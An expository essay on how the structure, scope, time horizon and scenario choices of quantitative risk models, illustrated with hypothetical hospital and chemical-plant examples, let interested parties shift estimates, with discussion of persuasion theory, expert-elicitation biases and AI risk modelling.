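# How interested parties shape risk assessments through model structure, scope and choice of scenarios

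## Risk models and the interests of the people who build them

Quantitative risk assessment is a method for estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, mostly when the harm is too rare to count. It developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries, and its first large application was the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power plant accidents. Regulators now want something like it for artificial intelligence. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody has agreed on what that is.

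A risk assessment rests on a risk model, a structured description of how a harm could come about. The model has parameters, which are numbers such as the probability that a valve fails, and a structure, which consists of the events it includes and the links between them. The person who chooses them often works for a party with a stake in the result, such as a company seeking a licence, a residents' group hoping to block it, or a regulator who would be blamed for an accident. People have long suspected that these parties influence the result more through the model's structure, and through the scope of hazards, places and times the assessment covers, than by shading individual numbers, which they also do.

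A hypothetical hospital shows why it is plausible that interested parties shape risk assessments through their choice of scenarios. The hospital draws its power from the public grid, which fails twice a year, and keeps two diesel generators in the basement, either of which can carry the full load. Each generator fails to start once in fifty attempts. If the two fail independently, both fail in one outage out of 2,500, and the hospital loses all power about once in 1,250 years. Adding a once-a-century river flood that knocks out the local grid and fills the basement shortens that interval to about 93 years, without changing any of the original numbers. To get the same result without the flood, an analyst would have to raise each generator's failure rate from one in fifty to about one in fourteen, which would be inconsistent with the hospital's own test log.

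Adding the flood also meant estimating its frequency, though. Had the analyst put it at once in 100,000 years, adding it would have changed almost nothing. Leaving an event out is arithmetically the same as giving it a frequency of zero, so structure and numbers are less distinct than the claim implies. But an omission is harder to notice. Most reviewers would notice a flood frequency of zero at a riverside hospital, but they would notice that the flood was missing altogether only if they already had a list of hazards in mind.

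### From a definition of harm to a number

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They formally defined a risk as a set of triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question, about the time horizon. Analysts have to list scenarios before they can assign probabilities to them, and in practice several decisions come before the list.

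The analyst begins by defining the harm. For a reactor, this is usually damage to the fuel in the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. An assessment that stops there, which the industry calls Level 1, does not cover the release of radioactive material from the building. Level 2 adds the release, and Level 3 adds illness and economic loss, with wider uncertainty at each stage. For a hospital, the harm might be a minute without power or a death in intensive care, and the two call for different models.

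The analyst then sets the boundary of the assessment, deciding, for example, whether it covers the years when builders have half the hospital's electrical system dismantled, and whether it stops at the hospital wall or includes the road used to deliver diesel. Some matters stay in the model only as boundary conditions, which the analyst holds fixed, such as the assumption that a technician reaches the basement within ten minutes. If the assessment is about added risk, the analyst also has to choose a baseline situation to measure it against.

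Within that boundary, the analyst lists the initiating events that can begin a modelled sequence, such as a grid failure or the flood. Each event then gets an event tree, a diagram that works forward through the success or failure of every safeguard. After a grid failure, for example, generator A starts or does not, and if it does not, generator B starts or does not. Each route through the branches is called a pathway and ends in either safety or harm. A fault tree starts from a failure, here "no power", and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joining them with logical gates. All the causes beneath an AND gate have to occur, while any one of the causes beneath an OR gate is enough. Analysts combine the two diagrams. In the NRC's description of the practice for reactors, each safeguard in the event tree gets its own fault tree.

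In a single fault tree for the whole hospital, the two generators sit under an AND gate, which is why the risk looks so small. The flood enters through an OR gate above them and bypasses the redundancy. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. The choice of gate can matter as much as the list of events. If the hospital grows and needs both generators to carry the load, the AND gate becomes an OR gate. The hospital then loses power about every thirteen years even without the flood, although the generators' failure rate is still one in fifty.

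Modellers set the parameters only at this point, taking some from records and others from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Interested parties can influence these values too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against accepting a manufacturer's low failure probability for its own component on trust, partly because such figures tend to assume proper maintenance.

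The last step is to multiply along each pathway and add up the results:

F = Σ (f × p₁ × p₂ × …)

Here f is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, each p is the probability of the next failure given everything that has already gone wrong, and the sum runs over all the pathways that end in the harm. Even here, an analyst can make a structural choice without stating it, because estimating each p without regard to the earlier failures assumes that the failures are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models make this assumption, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

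Modellers first make structural choices about the harm, the boundary, the initiating events and the trees. They then make numerical choices about the probabilities and calculate the sum from both. Jackson and colleagues add that the structural choices are difficult to revisit afterwards.

AI risk modeling follows much the same order. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separate scenario building from quantification. For cyberattacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, then select a small set using historical data, plausibility and a judgment about where language models would help attackers most. Outside experts review the selection. This approach is sensible, and it also means that most of the narrowing happens before anyone estimates a probability.

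The same paper includes a small test of how well review catches false estimates. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for them, and sent the full set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer in one field. A deleted scenario would have been harder to catch, because the reviewer would not have had it in front of him.

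### What a model can be wrong about

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, revised in 2017, sorts gaps in analysts' knowledge into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values that go into the model, such as whether the generators fail once in thirty attempts or once in fifty. Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent part of the system in several ways and none is clearly more correct, such as how a pump seal behaves after losing its cooling. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out, including both omissions the analysts know about and those they don't.

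According to the guidance, the line between model and parameter uncertainty is not sharp, since changing a parameter can subtly change the form of the model. In practice, however, analysts treat the two quite differently. They have a mature routine for parameters, in which they give each one a probability distribution and carry the spread through to the result. For model uncertainty, they typically pick one approach and go on. For known omissions, the NRC accepts a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation meant to show that the missing item could not matter much. For unknown omissions, it relies on safety margins. The error band around a published estimate therefore tends to reflect parameter uncertainty. In the hospital's case, a careful band around 1,250 years could accurately reflect uncertainty about the generators while leaving out the river entirely.

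Critics of the Reactor Safety Study took this point further, arguing that no such analysis deserves trust because a finite list of scenarios cannot cover everything that could happen. Kaplan and Garrick granted the premise but replied that every alternative to building reactors faces the same difficulty, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. They also proposed adding a scenario called "other", with a probability that reflects how long the world has gone without such an event. This makes the omission explicit as a number that people can debate, but it also gives interested parties another number to dispute, and the hospital could not learn from it that its generators should be moved upstairs.

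### Wanting an answer

Psychologists distinguish two sources of systematic error in judgment, cognitive bias and motivational bias. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between the answer a person gives and the answer a formal rule gives. It can arise even when the person doesn't care how things turn out. In a motivational bias, the desirability or undesirability of an event, outcome or choice influences the judgment.

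Motivational bias can be unconscious. A contractor who understates costs to win a bid does so knowingly, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that software teams also underestimate how long their projects will take, even when nobody is pressing them and they have nothing to gain from a wrong date. The National Academies warn that analysts may "inadvertently" bias a result by trimming a database to remove "inconvenient possibilities". An engineer who has worked at a hospital for ten years, and would have to ask its board for money to move the generators, may never get round to looking at the flood map.

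Interests can also push an estimate up. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a bias towards caution, in which people overstate a harm because they dread it, and they observe that environmental risk analyses often use "conservative" models on purpose. "Conservative" there means erring on the high side, whereas Jackson and colleagues use it for the opposite when they write that AI developers have strong incentives to present their systems' risks "conservatively". The hospital's engineer might want a third generator and a bigger department, and a firm that sells flood barriers has an obvious interest in a high estimate of flood risk. They can raise an estimate by widening the scope, or by listing overlapping pathways so that the same event is counted twice. Kaplan and Garrick insist on mutually exclusive categories to prevent this double counting.

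### Three explanations for a missing pathway

Suppose a hospital's risk assessment leaves out floods. The omission saves the hospital money, but that does not show why floods were left out.

The main reasons the NRC gives for incomplete models are that no method exists for modelling a mechanism, money is short, the analysts believe the mechanism's contribution is negligible, or they have not recognised it.

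Analysts may consider only equipment failures because a client, a law or a technical standard requires it. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) list the choice of boundaries and a regulatory setting that prescribes certain models and parameters among the sources of disagreement between risk analysts. The cyber method of Murray and colleagues is similarly limited. It is aimed at the risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, and they state that they do not claim it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

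The remaining possibility is that the flood's absence suited someone, who removed it, discouraged it or failed to look.

Three sorts of observation can help to tell these explanations apart.

| Why the pathway is missing | What documents show | Pattern across many assessments | What happens when the stake changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it or could afford to model it | No mention, or a note about missing data, methods or money | Gaps bear no relation to who paid | The gap stays until knowledge or budgets change |
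| A client, law or standard excluded it | A rule or contract that sets the limit | The same gap wherever the rule applies, whoever paid | The gap stays until the rule changes |
| Its absence suited someone | Drafts or messages that discuss the pathway and its effect on the result | Gaps favour whoever paid | The gap closes or moves |

Documents can settle the question of motive in a single case, but an unconscious motive leaves no documents, and many assessments give no reasons for their choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' published safety policies, grades the policies on whether they justify what they exclude. It gave one developer 10% on that criterion for leaving out loss of control over AI systems without an explanation. The missing explanation is a flaw in the policy, but it is consistent with every row of the table.

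The search for patterns has a precedent in research on large construction projects, whose forecasts tend to understate costs. *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts how the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues tested technical, psychological and political-economic explanations against data on such forecasts. An article in the construction magazine ENR reports that political explanations fitted best and that interviews with forecasters supported this finding. Part of the argument is that overruns have stayed high for seventy years, although honest technical error should have shrunk as methods improved. These studies concern numbers, though, and costs can be understated more often than overstated without deceit. If governments choose the projects with the lowest cost estimates, they will disproportionately build those whose costs somebody innocently underestimated.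 A pathway can also be missing from a risk model without deceit, since a client can hire an analyst who sincerely regards floods as a distraction.

A change in the stake is the most informative of the three observations, provided that nothing else changes with it. Outside the laboratory, something else usually changes too. For example, a flood at a neighbouring hospital would alter what the board has to lose, but it would also teach the board's engineers about the flood risk to basements. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving all participants the same facts and assigning them to sides at random.

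The explanations can also be true together. A client may write narrow terms of reference because a wide assessment would be awkward, or an industry may help to draft a standard that leaves out a scenario that would be difficult for it. The analyst has then followed the mandate in good faith, but whoever wrote it had an interest in the result.

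## How the choice of structure changes a risk estimate

Imagine a chemical plant where three kinds of event can start an accident. A pump fails once in ten years on average (0.10 a year), a pipe breaks once in a hundred (0.01), and a maintenance crew makes a dangerous mistake once in fifty (0.02). Two safeguards, a shut-off valve and a scrubber that cleans escaping gas, can each prevent a toxic release on their own. Each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the yearly frequency of releases is

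(0.10 + 0.01 + 0.02) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000013

or 1.3 in 100,000, which is one release in about 77,000 years. These inputs are fictional, so only the relative size of the changes below is of interest.

| Change to the original model | Releases a year | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard fails 0.7% of the time | 0.0000064 | Half |
| A tenth of safeguard failures have a common cause | 0.00014 | 11 times |
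| A flood (0.002 a year) defeats both safeguards half the time | 0.0010 | 78 times |
| A fourth initiating event (0.01 a year) | 0.000014 | 1.08 times |
| Each safeguard fails 10% of the time | 0.0013 | 100 times |

An analyst who wants a lower risk estimate can reduce the failure probability of each of the two safeguards from 1% to 0.7%, which might pass as an honest difference of opinion. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, this cuts the estimate by about half.

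The common cause could be a shared power supply, or a technician who calibrates both safeguards wrongly. Each safeguard still fails 1% of the time, 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.9% from causes of its own. The probability that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 in the original model. To get back to 0.0001 by shading the failure rates, the analyst would have to claim that each safeguard fails only once in a thousand demands. If the shared cause accounted for one failure in a hundred instead of one in ten, the risk would be only about double the original estimate. American nuclear assessments include common-cause failures as important contributors to risk, as Zhegang Ma notes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. They take the size of the effect from a database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the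 regulator.

The flood adds 0.001 releases a year, about 99% of the new total. Lowering the safeguards' assumed failure probability to 0.7% would then change the total by less than 1%. How often a flood defeats both safeguards matters much more. If it did so one time in twenty instead of one in two, the risk would be about nine times the original instead of 78 times.

In the bottom two rows, a number matters more than structure. Adding a fourth initiating event, such as a faulty instrument, hardly changes the estimate. But if the safeguards are a new design with no service record, nobody may know whether they fail 1% or 10% of the time, and that uncertainty affects the estimate more than including the flood does. Adjusting a number also works better for someone who needs only a small change. If the regulator allows one release in 100,000 years, the original estimate is slightly over the limit,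 and deleting maintenance errors from the model would still leave it at 1.1 in 100,000. Lowering the safeguards' assumed failure rate from 1% to 0.87% would bring it within the limit.

### Choices about what to count

The estimate so far counts releases of gas. Suppose one release in ten kills somebody. Using the same model, a company that counts only fatal accidents can report a risk of 1.3 in a million a year, while a residents' group that counts every emergency in which the plant has to rely on its safeguards can report one emergency about every eight years.

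The time horizon has a similar effect. A 1.3 in 100,000 chance of a release each year is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 1,900 over forty years of operation, but the second figure sounds worse. The horizon also determines which years the analysts look at. An assessment of the first ten years leaves out corroded pipes, so it underestimates the risk for an old plant. Extending the horizon past the date when the company will replace its pumps can lower the average yearly risk.

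Counting a larger population can raise the estimated death toll while lowering the average individual risk. If a gas release kills ten of the thousand people who live within a kilometre, averaging over the whole town of 100,000 divides the individual risk by a hundred. If the gas also drifts into the town and kills forty more, including the town multiplies the death toll by five. Analysts can have purely technical reasons for such choices. When Lauridsen and colleagues described an ammonia storage plant for several teams to assess, they assumed a denser population than the real site had, because very low doses would have made the teams' results harder to compare. Their description included a stadium used for a few hours a week and a resort crowded in summer, so the death toll also depended on the hour and season of the accident.

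Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose the plant replaces an older one that has 5 releases in 100,000 years. The project prevents 3.7 releases in 100,000 years compared with the old plant, but adds 1.3 compared with an empty field. The first comparison is fair if the old plant would otherwise have kept running, and misleading if it was about to close. Estimating how much AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks likewise requires knowing what attackers achieve without it. Jackson and colleagues expect this to become harder for AI risk modellers, because attackers who don't use AI will be harder to find as it becomes part of ordinary operations.

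Analysts cannot model everything, so they also screen out events they consider negligible. A rule that drops initiating events rarer than once in a hundred years would drop the flood, and with it nearly all of the risk. Screening by each pathway's contribution to the result is safer, but the outcome then depends on how finely the analyst divides the pathways. Pipe breaks together contribute one release in a million years, which is above a cut-off of one in ten million. If the analyst lists twenty sections of pipe separately, each falls below the cut-off and the estimate no longer includes pipe breaks. Screening out minor protections can also raise an estimate. Ignoring a water curtain that would stop half of all releases doubles the result.

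Including human responses in the model also changes the estimate. If operators notice the trouble and shut the plant down by hand nine times out of ten, the risk falls to a tenth of the original. If instead an operator mistakenly switches off both safeguards once in a thousand emergencies, the risk rises to eleven times the original. Lauridsen and colleagues excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors from their exercise. Jackson and colleagues observe that most AI risk models show one likely attack against one assumed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes during the same attack. Holding their behaviour fixed overstates the risk if defenders adapt faster and understates it if attackers do.

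The number of steps in a pathway matters because the probabilities multiply. Five steps that each have a probability of 0.8 give 0.33, and ten such steps give 0.11. If the ten steps are the original five, each split in half, each half should have a probability of about 0.89 and the result should stay at 0.33. An analyst who keeps using 0.8 cuts the estimate to a third merely by adding detail. An analyst can also make the estimate too low by forgetting that there may be more than one way past each step. If every step has a second, independent route that also works 80% of the time, its probability rises to 0.96, and ten steps give 0.66. Advocates and critics in the debate over AI catastrophe both use such chains. Longer chains also leave more room for hidden correlations. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten have forty-five.

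### Why an interested party might prefer structure

A plant owner who puts a valve's chance of failure at 0.7% has to defend that number. The regulator can ask for the valve's test records, and another expert can propose 1.2%. An owner who leaves flooding out of the assessment gives them no number to check. Yet the omission is a stronger claim than any estimate would have been. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, make this point about diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An arrow allows for an influence of any strength, including none, whereas a missing arrow rules it out. They add that it is unclear whether people who draw such diagrams appreciate the difference.

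If somebody asks about the flood, the owner can often point truthfully to the contract or the budget. By the time outside reviewers see a draft, the analysts have spent months collecting pump data and building trees around it, and adding an initiating event would take more time and money. Experience at the plant may not correct the omission either, because staff record what they already think matters. They log every pump failure, but perhaps nobody writes down how high the river came in March. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a theoretical result that people who ignore a variable at the start may never learn that it matters, and may become more convinced that the variables they do track are important. They also cite a field study of seaweed farmers in which this happened.

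These advantages mostly help a party that wants a low estimate. The total is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each pathway, so leaving out a pathway can only lower it. This is why participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods for AI may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Objectors who want a high estimate have to add the flood in writing, with a frequency that the company can dispute. They can also leave out a safeguard. Leaving out the scrubber multiplies the original result by a hundred, but the company knows it has a scrubber and will point out the omission. If interested parties do work through omissions, we would expect companies' models to lack hazards and objectors' models to lack protections, and the missing hazards to be harder to spot.

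Leaving out the flood is also risky for the owner, because flood maps are public and an objector who notices the omission can use it to discredit the whole assessment. The difference between 1% and 0.87% is unlikely to discredit anyone. An interested party that expects hostile, well-informed reviewers may therefore do better with many small adjustments to the numbers than with one large omission.

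### The theory of persuasion by models

Economists have studied formally how someone can change another person's mind without altering the facts. In the theory that Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) set out in *Using Models to Persuade*, a persuader and a receiver see the same history of outcomes. The receiver has prior beliefs about some unknown state of the world and a default way of interpreting the history. The persuader proposes a different interpretation, which the theory calls a model. It is narrower than a risk model, and consists of a rule that gives the probability of the observed history in each possible state. The receiver adopts the new model if it makes the history at least as probable as the default did:

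Pr(history | new model) ≥ Pr(history | default)

Both probabilities are averages over the receiver's prior beliefs. The receiver then uses the winning model to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts on the result.

Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor has to estimate the chance that the sixth will succeed, and begins by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If one constant rate governs all the startups, as it does in this example, the estimate is 57%. The entrepreneur's promoter argues that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The investor adopts this false model because it fits the history better. The history has a probability of 8.3% under the false model and 1.7% under the true one. A plant manager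 whose log shows two bad years followed by three good ones can make the same argument without altering the log, by choosing a time horizon that covers only the years since the refit.

The theory's main result is a trade-off between how well a model fits the history and how far it moves the receiver. If a model implies that the history was bound to happen, it fits perfectly, but then the history carries no information and the receiver has no reason to change their mind. A model that treats the history as strong evidence for something the receiver thought unlikely has to treat the history itself as unlikely, so it fits badly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam turn this into an exact limit. Even if the receiver will consider any model at all, the persuader can raise the receiver's belief in a state no higher than

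prior belief in that state ÷ Pr(history | default)

This follows from Bayes' rule, because no model can give the history a probability above 1 in any state, and the adopted model has to fit the history at least as well as the default. In one of their examples, an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is good and will buy if that belief reaches 50%. The fund did well last year, which had a probability of 35% under the investor's default model. Using that model, the investor would arrive at 43% and not buy. A broker who proposes a different model can raise the belief up to 20/35, or 57%, and the investor would then buy. If the investor had started at 10%, no model could raise the belief to 50%.

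Knowing the true model gives a receiver only limited protection. When outcomes are largely random, the true model fits any particular history poorly, and a persuader who has seen that history can tailor a model to fit it better. In the startup example, the promoter can raise the investor's estimate from 57% to 99% if the investor is willing to consider every possible interpretation. More data can make this worse if the data are open to interpretation, because the persuader has more material from which to build a model.

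Competition between persuaders does not reliably bring out the truth. If one persuader's model fits the history imperfectly, an opponent can win with a better-fitting one, so both have reason to choose models under which the history was inevitable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one persuader wants a high estimate, another wants a low one, and the receiver will consider any model, the receiver ends up with their prior beliefs. The investor goes back to 50%, as if the five startups had provided no evidence. Somebody who wants the investor to reach the correct 57% does best by replacing the true model with a false one that gives the same estimate and fits the history 29 times better. The promoter can then raise the investor's estimate no higher than 76%. Similarly, a regulator who hears experts from both the company and the residents' group could end up learning nothing from an informative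 accident record. The evidence keeps some of its effect when the receiver will consider only some models. The order of argument can also matter, since the first persuader may frame the evidence so well that no later argument can undo it.

These results assume that receivers invent no models of their own and ignore both the persuader's motives and the fact that the persuader chose the model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find broadly similar results when receivers require a better fit from biased persuaders, though such receivers also respond less to all data, including good data. Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that people choose one model instead of averaging several. *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) found that the most common rule was to put full weight on the model that fitted best.

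A more serious limitation for risk assessment is that the theory concerns the interpretation of data, and rare disasters may provide almost no data to interpret. Suppose the chemical plant has run for forty years without a release. That record had a probability of 99.95% under the original model and 96% with the flood included. Both models fit the record well, so by the formula above, reinterpreting it could hardly change anyone's beliefs. In such a case, the risk assessment gives the regulator something closer to prior beliefs, which the theory assumes are outside the persuader's control. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that if receivers were willing to accept a prior proposed by persuaders, the persuaders could produce any belief they liked. Their limit on persuasion therefore applies better to hazards with a long and messy record than to accidents that have never happened. Aina's *Tailored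 Stories* extends the theory to persuaders who have to offer interpretations before they know what the audience will observe, which is closer to the position of an analyst assessing a plant that has not opened.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also leave out selective reporting. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) comes closer to the missing flood, because its persuader decides which variables the audience hears about. In its example, people with MBAs earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead to both the degree and the salary. A business school tells an employee about work experience, which is unrelated to having an MBA in general but related to it among people with the same salary. The only causal diagram of these three variables that fits the pattern has the degree raising earnings, so the employee draws a false conclusion from accurate data. If an employer tries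 to correct it by mentioning ability, the employee will still see a connection that ability doesn't explain, so the employer has to mention social skills too. In general, correcting a false link requires mentioning every common cause, while establishing one often takes only one or two well-chosen variables.

This asymmetry favours whoever alleges a harm. If people who live near the plant have more asthma, a company that wants to show it is not responsible may have to account for traffic, damp housing, smoking and any other factor associated with living there. The result depends on the audience seeing complete and accurate statistics for every variable it hears about. That is a strong assumption for asthma and impossible for disasters that have not occurred. Ambuehl and colleagues also consider it an open question whether people who learn of an unexpected correlation revise their view of what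 causes what, as the theory assumes, or look for another variable that would let them keep it.

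## Why corrections to expert probabilities do not reach the structure

Risk analysts have known for decades that experts give biased probabilities, and have developed procedures to correct the bias. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of these procedures, reports that their designers have mainly tried to reduce cognitive biases in probability judgments. The procedures improve experts' answers to questions that have already been chosen. An expert who gave exactly the right probability for every branch of the chemical plant's model would still arrive at 1.3 releases in 100,000 years. The true figure is 78 times higher because the model leaves out the flood.

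### What the usual remedies correct

Training usually comes first. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe sessions that familiarise experts with the procedure and warn them about overconfidence and about availability, the tendency to overrate events that come easily to mind. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow if an analyst asks for the failure rate that the valve has a 75% chance of staying below. They do better when the analyst names a rate, say 2%, and asks how likely the true rate is to be lower. A trained expert gives a more realistic range for the valve's failure rate, but that range still describes only the valve.

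A scoring rule measures how close experts' probabilities come to what later happens. A common one gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Experts minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Hypothetical bets serve the same purpose when the analyst cannot wait for the outcome. If an expert says the valve's failure rate is as likely to be above 1% as below it, the analyst offers a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that the rate is above 1% and one that it is below. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts prefer one of the bets, and that it is then easy to persuade them to adjust their estimate until they have no preference. Both techniques bring the stated number closer to the expert's belief. But the score covers only the questions asked. If those are all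 about the valve, an expert who worries about the river every spring gets the same score as one who has never noticed it, provided they give the same answers.

Calibration means testing experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, the analyst can widen that expert's later ranges or give them less weight. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a more elaborate version, in which the analyst uses a statistical model to estimate an expert's biases from past estimates and correct new ones. Calibration can only correct estimates that experts have made. To test in the same way whether an expert's lists of hazards are complete, the analyst would have to compare old lists with the accidents that followed, but there would be almost no data on accidents expected once in thousands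 of years.

Using several experts reduces the errors that differ from person to person. If nine experts err independently, the error in their average is typically about a third of one expert's. Opposite leanings can also cancel out, for instance when the panel includes people from both the company and the residents' group. But all nine answer the same questionnaire, so anything it omits is missing from all their answers. Close agreement among them may even make the omission harder to suspect.

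In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in models of cyberattacks. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, had ten factors. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, over at least two rounds. Murray and colleagues, who set out the method, also provide for forecasting advice, calibration exercises and practised forecasters who question the experts' reasoning. All of this work goes into the estimates, although outside specialists separately review the scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies panels of experts simulated by language models, which could save months of work, but the simulated experts also supply estimates for an existing model.

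### Where the 2015 taxonomy places motives

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list 26 biases and consider nine of them easy to correct. For example, few people still insist that two events together are likelier than one of them alone once someone explains the logic. Another twelve are cognitive biases that tend to persist after explanation, including overconfidence and the omission of important variables. They consider the remaining five, which are motivational, hard to correct. They then divide the modelling of uncertainty into three tasks and assign biases and remedies to each.

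| Task | Motivational biases listed | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the events and variables | Confirmation | Prompting for missing events, group work, stimulating creativity |
| Assessing their probabilities | Affect, desirability | Probability training, several experts, counterfactuals, hypothetical bets, asking about fixed values |
| Aggregating the probabilities | Desirability | Balanced groups, a mix of individual and group work, counterfactuals, hypothetical bets |

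Confirmation bias is a wish to confirm what one already believes, which makes people unconsciously selective about evidence. An engineer who is convinced that the plant is safe may think only of events it can withstand. An owner who knows that the river floods but would rather leave floods out of the model is instead showing something closer to a desirability bias. The table lists desirability biases only from the second task onwards, partly because Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define them as distortions of estimates, such as how likely an event seems, and an event that is not in the model has no estimate to distort.

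They do recognise that a preference can shape a list. Their separate table about decisions includes a bias towards a preferred option when people identify alternatives, because it may lead them to exclude that option's competitors. But for the next task, identifying the events that could follow, confirmation is again the only motivational bias listed. According to the taxonomy, then, a company's preference might lead it to leave a rival site off the list of options, but not to leave the flood off the list of hazards. It is hard to see why the same preference would affect only one of the lists. They point out that there are few studies of how people generate events and that psychologists have largely neglected motivational biases, so the gap probably reflects a lack of research. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, extends the idea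 a little by warning that people may add an objective to a model because it favours their "pet" option. The 2015 table lists only cognitive biases for the task of identifying objectives.

The taxonomy does include a bias towards a preferred option, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the evidence for it "only anecdotal". Their example is a British environment ministry's biased estimates of probabilities and impacts, which are numbers rather than model structure. The taxonomy is therefore weak evidence both for and against the idea that interested parties influence assessments mainly through structure. Hämäläinen writes in *Behavioural issues in environmental modelling* that motives can be hidden in the framing of a problem and the boundaries of the system. For example, a party responsible for damage to nature can direct modellers to examine the desirable effects in more detail. But he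 also lists as a question for future research whether strategic omission of variables actually occurs in environmental modelling.

The remedies for the first task suit people who want to find what is missing. Participants write down ideas separately before discussing them, stick them on a wall, and have a facilitator who tries to keep them from worrying about how others will judge them. This helps people who are shy or forgetful. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) cites experiments in which people facing a decision named only about half as many objectives as they later recognised as relevant from a list, which is a good reason to use checklists. A checklist could remind an engineer of a flood they had forgotten. But if the engineer has chosen not to mention the flood, a facilitator who asks for unusual scenarios cannot tell whether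 the engineer is withholding it or did not think of it.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt assume that organisations can deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest by choosing their experts carefully. This doesn't help if the analyst who writes the questions has the conflict. They also describe the testing of remedies for motivational bias as "a virtually unexplored field". When they wrote, only scoring rules had been tested, with mixed results. Montibeller later reported an experiment in which counterfactuals, hypothetical bets and other techniques that push experts to consider more extreme values had limited effect.

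### Decomposition and the person who draws the tree

Decomposition means splitting one hard question into several easier ones. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend it to counter both wishful thinking and excessive caution. Someone who hopes the plant is safe might say that a release is practically impossible. If the analyst asks how often the pump fails, how often the valve then fails, and how often the scrubber fails when the valve has failed, the same person has to give three numbers, at least two of which can be compared with the plant's records. They may also not have worked out what the three numbers imply when multiplied.

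But someone has to decide how to split the question, and each split is another structural choice. Splitting can also remove knowledge that an overall estimate would have contained. An engineer who estimates how often plants like this one release gas may remember one that flooded, and raise the estimate accordingly. If the engineer is asked only about pumps and valves, the answers won't reflect that flood. Murray and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their models of cyberattacks. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to connect with tests of AI systems, but modellers have to spell out particular pathways to ask them, and will inevitably miss some real possibilities. The team therefore avoids splitting a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than letting experts consider all the possibilities at once. This rule is sensible, but the modeller still has to judge when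 it applies.

Modellers have a standard way to allow for causes they have left out. Suppose a harm has several independent causes in the model, and that cause i brings it about with probability pᵢ. The probability of the harm is then

1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where λ, called the leak term, is the probability that something outside the model causes the harm. It does much the same job as the category "other" that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance and say that they do not claim to have included every path, but for simplicity they set it to zero in their first models. In the plant's model, the leak term would be the only place for the flood. To give it a sensible value, somebody would have to think about what the model lacked, which is the question that the other remedies never raise.

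How a tree divides the causes can also change the probabilities that experts assign. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe an equalising bias, in which people start by spreading probability evenly over the branches and then adjust too little. Suppose an analyst asks whether a release would most likely come from a pump failure, a pipe break or a maintenance error. An expert who starts from an even split gives maintenance a third. If the analyst divides maintenance errors into three kinds, there are five branches, and maintenance starts with three fifths. A company that would rather blame its contractors than its equipment could benefit from this without asking any expert to adjust an estimate. Ranking the causes before assigning probabilities reduces the bias. Comparing several decompositions would help expose it, but this requires an analyst who is willing to draw more than one tree.

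### When experts change the model

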